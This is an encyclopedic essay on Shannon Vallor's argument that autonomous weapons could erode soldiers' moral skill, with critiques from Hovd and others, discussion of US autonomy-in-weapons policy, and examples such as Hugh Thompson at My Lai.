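# Shannon Vallor's argument that military automation morally deskills soldiers

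## What moral skill, military virtue and deskilling mean

Moral deskilling is the loss or devaluation of moral skills when the practices that build them disappear. The philosopher Shannon Vallor warns that automation could morally deskill soldiers. Soldiers learn to use force with judgment and restraint by repeatedly making decisions about force, so an army that hands those decisions to machines may end up without people who can make them or supervise the machines that do. Vallor does not claim that this has happened, only that it could if armed forces automate these decisions and do nothing to maintain the skills.

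Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes a decision of this kind in his book *Army of None* (2018), and Hovd (2023) retells it in *Tools of war and virtue*. In 2004 Scharre was with a sniper team near the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan, scouting Taliban infiltration routes, when nearby villagers spotted the team. A girl of five or six then came along the trail with a couple of goats. The herding was a thin cover, and she was there to spot for Taliban fighters. By Scharre's account, the laws of war made her a combatant and therefore a lawful target. Shooting her was unthinkable to the team, and nobody raised it as an option when they discussed the failed mission afterwards. The soldiers saw without discussion that it would be wrong, and Vallor wants to know where that ability comes from and what sustains it.

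Vallor developed the argument at Santa Clara University and now holds a chair in the ethics of data and artificial intelligence at the University of Edinburgh. In *Armed Robots and Military Virtue*, Vallor (2014) described three ways in which armed robots might damage the moral standing of soldiers. They could blur the difference between virtuous service and mere military action, shrink the profession in which soldiers cultivate virtue, and weaken the expectation of decent motives that gives rules of engagement some of their force. *The Future of Military Virtue* (Vallor, 2013), which cites that chapter as forthcoming, made deskilling central to the case. The paper was written for a NATO conference on cyber conflict and covers drones, robots, and software that ranks targets or launches counterattacks on computer networks.

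Two years later, Vallor (2015) generalized the claim in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*. She used weapons as one of three examples, alongside new media and social robots, and also discussed moral upskilling, in which a technology or a new practice improves moral skill.

Vallor gives the fullest statement of the underlying theory in her book *Technology and the Virtues* (2016). She argues that people need "technomoral virtues", meaning skills and strengths of character that suit life with twenty-first-century technology. She explained on a Notre Dame Technology Ethics Lab podcast that she fuses the two words because she thinks technology and values cannot be studied apart. She lists twelve virtues, including honesty, courage and care. The last, technomoral wisdom, unifies the others and is roughly practical wisdom for people whose technology keeps changing the situations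 they must judge. The chapter on robots covers both combat and caregiving. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she draws there on the Confucian philosopher Mengzi's idea that there are troubles "a good human being will not avoid". In her earlier papers, Vallor asks what soldiers would lose if machines took over the hard decisions. In the book, she adds that a good person would not want to be rid of some of those decisions.

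How much soldiers still decide depends on how an armed force sets up a weapon. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A person is "in the loop" when that person must decide each attack, "on the loop" when the machine acts under the person's supervision and the person can veto its actions, and "out of the loop" when the machine acts and no one can stop it. Vallor uses "on the loop" inconsistently. She explains it as veto power, but in her example from network defence, the supervisor "on the loop" must approve every counterattack, and most writers would call that person "in the loop". The difference matters to her worry because someone who must decide each time may get more practice than someone who can only object.

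### Deskilling in the factory

The word "deskilling" comes from the sociology of work. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman argued that owners use machinery to separate control of a job from its execution. Engineers and managers take over the knowledge workers once had, and the workers are left minding equipment. In one of his examples, a coal-tar distillery in Lyons in 1949, training a good distiller had once taken about six months, but with continuous distillation and more sensitive instruments it took three weeks. Braverman wrote that few of the observers who admired the chemical operator's clean new job of reading instruments and keeping charts had asked whether it is harder to learn to read a dial than to tell the time.

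He blamed capitalist ownership, not the machines. A small crew with engineering knowledge could in principle run an automatic factory and share out the routine work, but he thought such ownership prevented it. Hovd points out that on this account the total knowledge in production increases even as most workers lose command of it, so deskilling is more a shift of power from labour to capital than a loss to society.

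Vallor accepts this account of how deskilling happens but objects to deskilling on different grounds. She grants that it can deprive workers of money, autonomy and standing, but argues that people may also regret it because the skill was worth having in itself. Even if machines could make every beautiful and useful object, she says, it would still be sad if no human being could. She thinks moral skill has far more intrinsic value than craft skill, so she would still worry even if a machine fought as lawfully as the best soldier. She also thinks soldiers' moral skills are useful in practice, so readers who would not regret the loss of handicraft can still accept her concern about soldiers.

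Computers made the deskilling thesis harder to defend. Attewell (1987), in *The Deskilling Controversy*, attacked Braverman's version on theoretical, empirical and methodological grounds, as part of a wider shift in opinion. Handel (1999), in *Is There a Skills Crisis?*, recounts that most researchers in the 1970s saw a glut of skilled Americans and too few jobs that could use them, but that a decade later sociologists tended to think technology was multiplying high-skill jobs. Handel's own analysis of census and labour-force data found that skill requirements rose between the early 1960s and the late 1990s, with little sign of a sudden acceleration, and he judged the role of computers ambiguous. He also distinguishes changes in the tasks within a job from changes in how many people hold each kind of job, which economists had tended to conflate. Technology could cause either change in an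 army. An operator's work might narrow to watching a screen, or there might be fewer posts in which soldiers decide about force.

Vallor concedes most of this. She writes that computers relieved many workers of filing, copying and collating and gave them more demanding work, which is a large part of why scholars stopped talking about deskilling. She concludes that whether a given technology deskills anyone is an empirical question that depends on where and how people use it. The factory record therefore shows how workers in an occupation can lose skills, but it doesn't make it likely that soldiers will. The dispute about Braverman also continues. Fifty years on, a special issue of the journal New Proposals (2026) extends his analysis to care work and to software that uses AI to plan production.

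### Virtue and the skill it needs

A virtue is a settled trait of character, acquired by practice, that disposes a person to act well for the right reasons. Habituation is the process of acquiring a trait or skill by repeatedly doing the acts that belong to it. Aristotle said that people become brave by doing brave things, just as builders learn to build by building. Stichter takes this comparison as his starting point in *Virtue as a Skill*.

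Vallor's example is honesty. A beginner needs an honest person to copy. After enough truth-telling, she starts to see for herself what honesty is and why it is good, and telling the truth comes more easily. Eventually she can judge whom to tell, when, how, and how much. A doctor who has to give a frightened patient a bad diagnosis must make all of these judgments in a minute or two, and a rule against lying is not enough to make them by. She needs practical wisdom (Aristotle's *phronesis*), which is the ability to see what matters morally in a particular situation and to judge well what to do.

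Research on expertise, as Stichter summarises it, finds that people reach an acceptable level with repetition and then stop improving unless they seek out feedback and work on their errors. He accepts that full virtue will be rare if it resembles expertise, much as expert drivers are rare even though most adults can learn to drive safely. So an army could hardly count on having moral experts in every platoon, but it might reasonably expect its soldiers to be morally competent.

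Vallor uses "moral skill" to mean practical moral know-how. She relates it to Aristotle's three conditions for a virtuous act, which are that the agent must have knowledge, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchangeable character. Moral skill supplies the knowledge. A soldier who knows when to hold fire but forgets it when a friend has just died has the skill but not the virtue, because he is unreliable. The same is true of a soldier who holds fire only because someone is filming, because he acts for the wrong reason. A third soldier who always means well but cannot tell a farmer running for cover from a fighter changing position lacks the skill, and his good intentions do not make up for it. Vallor therefore calls moral skill necessary for virtue but not sufficient. An army that lost it could have no virtuous soldiers, although keeping it would not guarantee them.

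In her 2015 article, which Hovd quotes, Vallor compares moral skill to a "scaffold" on which virtue may or may not take hold. Hovd doubts that Aristotle's text supports a separate layer of skill beneath virtue. But he grants that deskilling would be just as serious a worry without one, because Aristotle thinks both virtues and skills come from habituation.

### What military virtue is for

Military virtue consists of the virtues a soldier's work requires, such as courage, honour, compassion and restraint in using force. Vallor thinks soldiers can be virtuous if they try to fight only as an excellent human being would, though she does not think war itself can be virtuous, since it usually wrecks the conditions in which people live well. She treats the ideal of military virtue as a kind of contract between soldiers and the society that sends them to fight, and it binds everyone in uniform,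 not only heroes.

The most direct benefit of this ideal is restraint. Soldiers who hold themselves to it have their own reason to spare civilians, and enemies who recognise each other as honourable professionals may also show each other limited restraint. The expectation that soldiers live up to the ideal also distinguishes them from mercenaries and criminals, who may use the same weapons on the same people. Killing is brutal whoever does it, but Vallor thinks this expectation gives it a moral context that protects the psychological integrity of those whom a society asks to kill.

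Her remaining claims concern what happens after a war. Augustine held that because war breeds cruelty and a lust for domination, soldiers have even more need of compassion and benevolence, so that some common morality survives until peace is possible. Vallor cites Cambodia, Rwanda and Srebrenica as places where armed forces abandoned such virtues and left a peace full of distrust and fear. She also contrasts American veterans of the Second World War, who came home to parades, with Vietnam veterans, who came home to a largely indifferent and often hostile public that could no longer see their service as virtuous.

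These examples illustrate Vallor's view more than they support it. Mass murder on the scale of Rwanda would damage any peace that followed, whatever people believed about the character of soldiers, and many Americans had turned against the Vietnam War itself. Her claim about restraint is stronger because it assumes only that what soldiers expect of themselves affects what they do. If so, military virtue is useful as well as admirable, and Vallor can argue that losing it might harm soldiers and civilians even if robots reduced casualties as their supporters predict.

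Moral deskilling in an army would be gradual and hard to see, and it could advance far without the army committing a crime. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence Without Moral Restraints* (2026), a recent restatement of the argument, describes military virtues that survive in name but with little substance, and contrasts this with a single breach of humanitarian law.

Moral deskilling differs from three related worries about automated warfare. Emotional distance from killing concerns what an operator feels about an attack, and a deskilled operator might feel a great deal and still judge badly. Moral injury is lasting psychological harm from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent what one believes to be wrong. It can afflict people whose moral judgment is sound, perhaps including the soldiers in *Conscientious Centaurs* who come to feel responsible for what an autonomous machine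 does. The third worry is that nobody can be held responsible when a machine kills wrongly. A law that made the commanding officer answerable could solve that problem without improving the officer's judgment about when to fire.

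## How Vallor's argument runs, from lost practice to lost judgment

Vallor never numbers her premises, but her 2013 paper supports this reconstruction:

1. Military virtue requires moral skill.
2. Moral skill requires repeated, real practice in the decisions it concerns.
3. Automation takes over the decisions that give soldiers this practice.
4. Supervising a machine that makes the decisions does not replace the practice.
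5. So automation threatens military virtue, unless armed forces keep up the practice in some other way.
6. That loss would be bad even if machines produced better outcomes than soldiers do.

Vallor's claim that military virtue requires moral skill is conceptual, because it follows from how she defines the two. Her claim that this skill develops through practice is partly conceptual, because Aristotle makes habituation part of his account of virtue, but it is also a claim about how people learn, and psychologists could show it to be wrong. Whether automation will take over the decisions that matter, and whether supervising will teach soldiers anything, are empirical questions about particular weapons and armies. Her claim that losing moral skill would be bad whatever the outcomes is a value judgment, which no experiment could settle.

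Vallor concedes that deskilling depends on context. She also accepts, crediting the philosopher Don Howard, that armies can lose moral skill without new machines, for example by encouraging officers to follow legalistic templates and decision trees instead of reasoning for themselves. Automation could then make an existing weakness much worse. But soldiers who already decide by checklist have less practice to lose, so automation itself would do less damage in such an army.

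### Why supervising may teach so little

Even if an army keeps its people involved as supervisors, Vallor expects supervision to call for a much narrower set of skills than deciding does, partly because supervisors will have so little time. Autonomous weapons are attractive because they act faster than people, and every pause for a human veto reduces that advantage. She reports that several systems already in use in 2013 left the operator a fraction of a second to object. That is too little time to find out who is inside a building, let alone consider whether the target is worth their lives. She also cites the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who pointed out that the delay on a satellite link alone is too long for combat between unmanned fighter aircraft.

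The fastest systems, however, tend to be defences against incoming rockets and missiles, and shooting those down never gave soldiers much practice in moral judgment. Vallor's point about time matters more for weapons that attack people, where an operator might have seconds or minutes to decide.

Vallor also mentions a US military research programme on swarms, in which one operator might supervise dozens or hundreds of robots. She suggests that the operator could have less discretion than an air traffic controller.

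In an invented example, a supervisor watches 40 systems, and each sends three requests an hour for permission to fire. That makes 120 requests an hour, or one every 30 seconds on average. If five arrive in the same minute, he has 12 seconds for each. If a proper check of the video and of nearby civilian buildings takes two minutes, he can check 30 requests an hour and must approve or refuse the other 90 without looking into them. To have every request checked, the army would need four supervisors, or it would have to give him ten systems instead of 40.

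Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or other evidence, would make this worse. Vallor takes the idea from Peter Asaro's work and does not estimate how strong the bias is, but the invented supervisor could easily develop it. If one request in a hundred is mistaken, he receives about ten bad requests and 950 good ones in a shift. He would be right 99 per cent of the time if he approved everything, and each good result would give him another reason to trust the machine.

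Vallor's conditions for expertise are repetition, learning from mistakes and successes, and correction by experts. The supervisor gets repetition, but only in answering yes or no to a question the machine framed. He doesn't look for the target, choose the moment, or ask whether his side could capture the man instead of killing him. He learns the outcome only if someone goes back to find out who died, and hundreds more requests may have arrived by then. When he refuses a request, he may never learn whether he was right.

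Correction is easier to arrange. A senior officer who once made such decisions herself could review the previous day's approvals with the supervisor. How much a supervisor learns therefore depends a good deal on staffing. An army that gave each supervisor fewer systems to oversee and reviewed the results could make the premise about supervision false, or at least much weaker.

### Who is qualified to overrule a machine

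Vallor uses a case from cyber-defence to make a further argument that does not depend on time pressure. An algorithm guards government networks. When it detects an intrusion, it proposes a counterattack on the system it has identified as the source, and a person approves or rejects each proposal. Vallor assumes for the sake of argument that the algorithm can be trusted to choose a proportionate response against the right party, and she sets automation bias aside. She then asks how the person could become qualified to judge the proposals. She argues that a supervisor deserves the authority to overrule a decision only if they have become expert in making decisions of the same or a similar kind, and in this setting people no longer regularly make them.

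Suppose the intruder has routed the attack through a hospital's computers. The supervisor has to weigh the harm to the hospital against the harm of letting the intrusion continue. Running such operations by hand would give a supervisor some idea of how often a counterattack spreads further than planned. A supervisor who had only ever approved requests would have to trust the algorithm's estimate.

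As a general rule, though, her claim about qualification is too strong. Patients refuse operations without being surgeons, and ministers call off military operations they could not have planned. A supervisor who sees a school bus next to the target doesn't need a long apprenticeship to say no. The claim is more convincing for close calls, where a supervisor must judge how much harm to bystanders a target justifies. Her wording also allows for experience of a "similar kind", so years of deciding about force elsewhere might qualify someone to supervise a machine.

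If the algorithm in this case always chooses justly, a supervisor who approves everything does no harm, and one who uses the veto might do some. The supervisor's lack of expertise has practical consequences only if the algorithm is sometimes wrong, and that possibility is presumably why an army would want a supervisor.

The problem could grow with time. The first people to supervise an autonomous weapon will probably include some who made decisions about force before it arrived and who can correct beginners. Their successors may have spent whole careers approving and rejecting requests, and those successors will train the next recruits. By then, nobody left in the unit might have the experience to notice that its standards had slipped.

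The United States is now creating careers of this kind. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command in September, along with new job categories in each military department, to provide career paths for "a new generation of autonomous warfighters". Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the memo set December 4 as the date for directing the services on career fields in robotics. The command is due to reach initial operating capability by October 2027. None of this is evidence of deskilling. That risk will depend largely on whether the services require people to first spend some years in jobs where they make decisions about force themselves, or recruit them straight into robotics.

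Vallor considers whether the software engineers who program the weapons could have the moral skill instead of soldiers. She replies that engineers would need practice too, and that they won't get it from ethics textbooks or legal briefs. She also doubts that simulators could carry enough moral weight to teach the skill.

### Snap judgments and US policy

Vallor expects some readers to object that soldiers rarely reflect anyway, since they make snap judgments under fire, and even when commanders can review a decision, conditions are seldom ideal. She answers that moral expertise is what makes good quick judgment possible. A virtuous person sees the right course of action without laborious calculation, and an army needs a lot of this ability to keep an operation from descending into moral chaos. She admits that not every commanding officer has it. But if nobody in the chain of command does,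 sound rules of engagement won't prevent disaster, because no one will be able to apply them well.

This is a good answer, but it weakens her point about short veto windows. If experts judge quickly, a supervisor with ten years in the infantry may judge well in 30 seconds, though a fraction of a second is too short for anyone. Short windows would do most harm to people who are still learning and need time to work out what the expert sees at once.

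Her critics might also say that US policy keeps people in control. The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012, and she quotes Wired magazine's headline about it, "A Human Will Always Decide When a Robot Kills You". She accepts that reading and treats the directive as a commitment to reject fully autonomous killing. But the directive called only for weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Human Rights Watch (2023) complains that neither this version nor its successor makes clear what level is appropriate. Senior officials could approve an autonomous weapon, and the department could waive their review in cases of urgent military need.

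The January 2023 revision kept the phrase about human judgment. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented it to reporters, called it "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by hitting objects rather than people are exempt from this approval if an operator supervises them. The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, so it does not cover the automated counterattacks Vallor discusses.

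Officials still describe the policy as stricter than it is. In June 2026, one told the news outlet NOTUS, for the article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this, since it lets officials approve autonomous weapons.

On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. In July, Just Security described the update as pending. The deadline fell in early September, and the 2023 text governs until the department issues a replacement.

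Vallor had three replies to the objection from US policy. The directive would expire in ten years, it bound only American forces, and it did not address the shrinking time that even semi-autonomous weapons leave for a decision. Expiry has not mattered so far, because the Pentagon reissued the policy in 2017 and replaced it with a similar one in 2023. However, a yearly review could change the rules much faster than an army could rebuild a lost skill. Her reply about time is the best, since it would hold even under a directive that required a person to approve every attack. Allowing operators to exercise judgment is of little use if they have never had the chance to develop it.

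### Whether better outcomes would make up for the loss

So far the worry is largely practical, that unskilled supervisors might let machines kill the wrong people. Vallor thinks there would be a loss even if the machines never did. For the sake of argument, she grants the hopes of the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who thinks robots could eventually fight more ethically than human soldiers because they would feel no anger, fear or desire for revenge, and would make fewer errors than the best-trained troops. She agrees that any fall in civilian deaths must count in a moral assessment of the weapons, but she still finds the loss regrettable, based on her comparison with lost craft skills.

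That comparison is doubtful, because making pots can be worth doing even when nobody needs a pot, but judging when to kill is worth doing only because there are wars. If fires stopped breaking out, nobody would start new ones to keep firefighters in practice. Vallor could answer that wars continue in her scenario, and the people who start, oversee and suffer from them would still need to know when killing is justified. That seems right, but it concerns the usefulness of moral skill, and the craft analogy was supposed to show that the skill is valuable in itself.

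She also doesn't say how much the loss would matter. If robots spared a thousand civilians, few people would think soldiers' moral skill worth those lives, and she never claims that it is. Her value premise gives armies a reason not to automate these decisions, but they would still have to weigh it against the reasons to automate.

One of those reasons is the harm that killing does to soldiers. The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued that a state fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary risk of death, and so should use drones wherever they are as effective as crewed aircraft. In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022), Erich Riesen extends the principle to psychological risk and to moral risk, by which he means the risk of being to blame for a wrongful death. He argues that if autonomous weapons obeyed the laws of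 war as reliably as the average human-controlled system, states would have strong moral reasons to use them, because fewer people would have to make life-and-death decisions.

Designers, testers and regulators would then often share the blame for mistakes. Riesen thinks this is better than leaving it with one young soldier, just as it is better for a hundred people to feel slight pain than for one person to be in agony. He says only that objections to the weapons have to outweigh these reasons. Moral deskilling is one such objection. Riesen wants fewer soldiers to make decisions about killing because the decisions harm them, but Vallor wants soldiers to keep making these decisions because that is how they learn.

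In *A Taste of Armageddon*, Cappuccio, Galliott and Alnajjar (2022) treat moral injury as a deterioration of character that a just society must try to prevent, and moral deskilling as the opposite risk to character. They conclude that using autonomous weapons to prevent moral injury raises "problematic trade-offs" for the cultivation of military virtue. These trade-offs arise because the same experience can both teach and injure. For example, a lieutenant who learns that the strike he ordered killed a family gets the kind of feedback that expertise requires, but he may never recover from it.

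Jonathan Alexander, a US Navy officer, doubts that the weapons would spare soldiers this injury. In *Conscientious Centaurs* (2025), he reads Cappuccio and his co-authors as holding that replacing soldiers with machines is ethically imperative, a stronger claim than the trade-offs they describe. He objects that they overlook how closely operators may identify with their machines. Bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan named their robots, sometimes held funeral-like rituals for destroyed ones, and on rare occasions risked their lives to protect them.

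People also feel responsible for things they could not control. A company commander carries a moral burden for what Marines do out of his sight. The philosopher Bernard Williams gives the example of a truck driver who kills a child through no fault of his own and still feels remorse. Alexander thinks an operator could feel the same about an unlawful killing by an autonomous weapon.

He presents this as a theoretical exploration, and his only data come from the crews of remotely piloted drones. One study he cites found no significant difference between drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft in rates of mental health diagnoses, including post-traumatic stress disorder. Another source he quotes reports more psychiatric symptoms among drone crews. These figures suggest that physical distance does not protect people from psychological harm. But drone crews still decide when to fire, so the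 figures don't show whether handing over that decision would protect them.

If Alexander is right, automation could deprive soldiers of practice in moral judgment and still leave them with the guilt. Riesen's case for the weapons would then be much weaker, though it would keep some force because automation might still expose fewer people to moral injury. If one supervisor replaced 40 drone crews, far fewer people would be at risk, but that supervisor might have many more deaths to live with.

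## Whether only war can teach soldiers its moral skills

Vallor states the premise about practice most strongly in her 2015 article. She grants that most modern armies have a rich tradition of teaching virtue, especially to officers, but says that military virtues "cannot be acquired in the classroom, or even in a simulator". In the same passage, which Hovd quotes, she argues that words like "courage" and "discipline" become more than slogans only in war, where situations keep changing and mistakes have lifelong moral consequences. If she is right, an army that automates its decisions about force has no other way to train the people who supervise the machines. If teaching and exercises can develop much of soldiers' moral skill, automation threatens that skill far less.

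Hovd, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, thinks this premise commits Vallor to treating military virtue as unconnected with ordinary virtue. He finds that implausible. If courage in battle is simply courage in a particular setting, a decent recruit already has much of what she needs to recognise right and wrong there. She doesn't need a new character, though she must learn to read the situation and may need new practical skills.

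He adds that the premise would undermine civilian control of the armed forces. Most members of the US Congress have never fought. If only war teaches people to judge war, they would be as unqualified to oversee the military as Vallor's inexperienced supervisor is to overrule a machine. Hovd also argues that the average modern soldier sees far too little combat to form moral habits from it, so military training must build on moral skills that soldiers bring from civilian life.

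The scarcity of combat is the most damaging of these points, because it means the premise undermines Vallor's conclusion. If soldiers can learn moral skill in using force only in war, then those who never fight have none for robots to take away. An army that has been at peace for twenty years would already have lost nearly all the skill she fears it could lose to automation.

Vallor could answer that deployments offer moral practice outside firefights, for instance at checkpoints or in dealing with refugees. Thompson, Granek and Vartanian (2026), in *Toward a framework of moral challenges in military operations*, review more than two decades of Canadian defence research, including a survey of about 5,000 military personnel in which over half reported experiences on deployment that could cause moral injury. But soldiers can be exposed to terrible events without getting practice in making moral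 decisions. One Canadian soldier who served in Bosnia described sitting in a compound, trained and armed, and watching gunmen shoot women and children while he could do nothing.

### What Vallor's premise needs to claim

Hovd's reading fits Vallor's words poorly. In the sentence about classrooms, she says that military virtues resemble "all virtues" in this respect, so she is applying a general view about practice to war. In her 2013 paper, Vallor wrote that military virtue keeps soldiers "morally continuous with society". She also wrote that compassion and courage call for very different things in battle than in civic life, which implies that they are the same virtues in both places. Similarly, a motorist may need experience of icy roads to drive well on them, but that doesn't make driving on ice a separate skill.

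These passages suggest a reply to Hovd, though Vallor does not give it herself. Good general character may be necessary but not sufficient for judging well in war, because a person also has to understand the situation she is in. Stichter retells a relevant example from the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse in *The Role of Motivation and Wisdom in Virtues as Skills*. Two people see a child being swept down a river, and both want equally to save him. One jumps straight in and cannot catch up with him. The other knows to run along the bank until she is well ahead of the child before jumping in. Much of the knowledge needed to act well has no moral content, and people acquire it through experience.

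War has its own knowledge of this sort. In Somalia in 1992, Colonel Michael Campbell, a US Marine, had orders to destroy three tanks on the edge of a poor civilian community. As his unit came into range, the turrets turned towards it, and his subordinates urgently asked to fire first. His superiors were also shouting over the radio for an attack, but he refused. The hatches then opened and children climbed out. The crews had abandoned the tanks in the night, and the children had been playing inside. French quotes this account in *War and Technology*. It offers only guesses about why Campbell hesitated. It may have been instinct, or something slightly wrong in the way the turrets moved.

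If Campbell could tell from the turrets, he needed to know how a trained crew turns a turret, which he could not have learned from kindness alone. But he could have learned it on a training range. The reply therefore supports a weaker premise than the one Vallor stated in 2015. Judging well in war takes experience of its particulars, but it is an open question how much of that experience an army can provide outside war.

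The weaker premise also makes civilian oversight less of a problem. Legislators can set limits, investigate abuses and decide whether a war should go on without being able to judge a difficult decision in the field. Sometimes their distance from the military may even help. In one of the experiments that Thompson and colleagues describe, participants played a commander deciding whether a military camp should let in civilians fleeing shellfire. Civilian participants split about equally, while about 80 per cent of military participants refused entry. The military participants tended to cite the longer-term interests of the deployment. They may have understood risks that the civilians missed, or they may have grown too used to putting the mission first. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, and an army could not find out by relying only on its own judgment.

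### Hugh Thompson at My Lai

In the My Lai massacre of 16 March 1968, US soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people in two hamlets of the Vietnamese village of Son My. Warrant Officer Hugh Thompson was flying an observation helicopter in support of the operation. The army believed the village was an enemy stronghold, but nobody fired at him. He grew more aware with each pass that something was terribly wrong on the ground, according to Americans Who Tell the Truth's *Hugh Thompson*.

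When Thompson realised what the soldiers were doing, he landed between them and the villagers, had his crew aim their machine guns at the American troops, and rescued a group hiding in a bunker. He landed again beside a ditch full of bodies, and his crew chief, Glenn Andreotta, waded in and brought out a boy who was covered in blood but unhurt. Thompson's report to his officers led to a ceasefire order. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, fellow officers shunned him for years as a turncoat. He and his crew eventually received the Soldier's Medal, and he lectured on battlefield ethics at the Military, Naval and Air Force academies.

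Hovd reports that Vallor treats Thompson as a perfect example of the moral ability people can show even in war. Hovd agrees, but doubts that Thompson gained this ability from war. Drawing on a biography by Trent Angers, he points instead to the Boy Scouts, the Episcopal Church, and Thompson's family in Georgia, which valued discipline and integrity and denounced the racism around it. He asks whether it is really impossible to imagine such a man supervising autonomous weapons well.

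Hugh Thompson's case counts against the strict premise that only war can teach soldiers its moral skills. The men doing the killing at My Lai were in the same war as Thompson and had not learned restraint from it. *2 AM Courage & My Lai*, a page from the U.S. Naval Academy's ethics course, likewise presents his conduct as courage in a situation nobody can prepare for in specific ways.

But tracing a heroic act back to the hero's upbringing explains less than it seems to. Many young Americans of Thompson's generation had been scouts and churchgoers, presumably including some of those who fired on the villagers. His childhood may explain why he was willing to intervene, but not how he recognized from the air, within a few passes, that this was a massacre and not a battle. Knowing what an ordinary sweep of a village looked like would have helped him recognize it, and someone who had only watched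 video feeds and approved requests might have taken longer.

### Deskilling as a change in the institution

Hovd thinks moral deskilling is a real danger, but he locates it in institutions. Soldiers act through an organisation whose roles, rules and equipment determine what they can do and what they owe to others. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that things outside the head, such as a notebook, can be part of a person's thinking. Hovd borrows this idea to suggest that the military as an institution is part of how soldiers reason about what to do. If technology changes the institution, soldiers' judgment may no longer be adequate, even though they themselves have not changed.

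He compares this to changes in the rules of basketball. The National Basketball Association widened the lane in front of the basket from 6 feet to 12 in 1951, and to 16 in 1964, which curbed tall stars such as George Mikan and Wilt Chamberlain. Each change made a big man who relied on playing close to the basket less good at basketball, even though he was as tall and as practised as before.

Hovd expects the disruptive change for armies to be in scale. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that a force could do a million times more killing by buying a million times more autonomous weapons, because they need no individual supervision. Suppose a commander orders one strike a week on a district, and each is expected to kill one bystander, which she reasonably judges proportionate to the military gain. At that rate, 52 bystanders die a year. If automation lets her order twenty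 such strikes a week, judging each the same way, 1,040 die a year, and people in the district live in constant fear. Every strike might pass the test she learned to apply, but that test doesn't cover whether the campaign's total harm is acceptable.

Hovd gives the US drone campaign against the Taliban and al-Qaeda as a recent example. Drones require less training than crewed aircraft and put no pilot in immediate danger. They made air strikes less expensive and less politically risky, so the United States could carry out more of them. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser under President Obama, argued that the technology did not in itself violate the laws of war. He said that the United States had used air strikes against enemy leaders since the Second World War, and that targeted strikes helped keep the war limited and proportionate. Hovd objects that considering the technology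 in itself leaves out the scale of its use, and therefore the harm to civilians who live beneath loitering armed aircraft.

A drone operator can hardly see that harm from a single mission. Hovd therefore thinks leaders are at greater risk of deskilling than operators, because they are responsible for the whole campaign. This usefully corrects the usual picture of a bored supervisor at a screen. The drone campaign illustrates Hovd's claim but doesn't prove it. Koh was making a legal case for a policy, and officials may have fully understood what the strikes did to civilians and judged it acceptable, which could be a moral failure without being a loss of skill.

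Hovd's worry and Vallor's could also reinforce each other. Armies promote their commanders from within, so the generals of the 2050s are junior officers now. If junior officers stop making decisions about force, some future general will have to judge the scale of a campaign with no experience of judging individual attacks.

Vallor and Hovd disagree more deeply about where moral knowledge should be. Hovd sees little problem if knowledge that professionals once held as intuition ends up in the design of machines and institutions, as long as the institution as a whole keeps it. Vallor would still regret the loss of the human skill.

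### Engineers, classrooms and simulators

Hovd's view makes it easier to believe that engineers could take over some of soldiers' moral work. The US Air Force seems to have expected something similar for technical skills. Vallor quotes its 2009 plan for unmanned aircraft, in which it predicted that it would need "relatively few mission directors" and that skills would shift from the field to "technology development offices". She objects that the plan does not address where anyone would learn the moral skills that go with using weapons.

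Engineers write rules months in advance and can consult officers who have fought, which a supervisor with only seconds to decide cannot do. But their rules will cover only the situations that somebody thought of, and an engineer writing targeting rules for tanks might never think of children playing in one. This approach also relies on officers with combat experience without producing more of them.

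Teaching ethics directly is cheaper, and armies are still investing in it. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that in September 2024 Australia's Chief of Army ordered a review of the profession, partly to instil a "virtue ethic" fit for contemporary war. Rebera and Wood (2025) also see strong reasons to keep educating soldiers in martial virtue. Vallor objects that study cannot replace practice.

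Vallor has some indirect support. In *The influence of moral reasoning on adolescent decision-making and stress responses* (2025), researchers put adolescents through a stressful social conflict in virtual reality and found that those who were better at moral reasoning did not make significantly more accurate choices. But the participants were not soldiers, and failing to detect an effect is weak evidence that there is none.

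The best evidence in favour of teaching comes from soldiers who were already at war. As Thompson and colleagues recount, Warner and colleagues (2011) assessed a programme in which US soldiers discussed ethical scenarios with their leaders during a combat deployment. Afterwards the soldiers reported less unethical behaviour and were clearer about how to treat non-combatants. Soldiers may underreport their own misconduct, especially after a course on the subject. Even if their reports were accurate, the result shows that teaching can help people who have current experience to reflect on, but not whether it would work without that experience.

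Simulation comes closer to practice. In 2013 Vallor called it "highly questionable" whether simulators could produce genuine virtue, and in 2015 she ruled it out. Both statements concern virtue, but deskilling threatens moral skill first. A simulator might teach a soldier to notice that a man is running for cover rather than changing position, even if it cannot make her reliable when she is terrified or grieving. In that case simulators could preserve much of the skill, and the rest of virtue would depend on other influences, including the upbringing that Hovd emphasises.

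Canadian researchers have evidence that exercises can engage trainees morally to some extent. They ran experiments during the final field phase of a course for United Nations military observers, who work unarmed. In a day-long exercise, reservists played militiamen and the civilians they abused, and the trainees did not know that researchers were studying their moral choices. When the victims were closer, trainees reported a stronger commitment to saving lives, though they did not become more confrontational. They also judged themselves more harshly when they could not save the victims.

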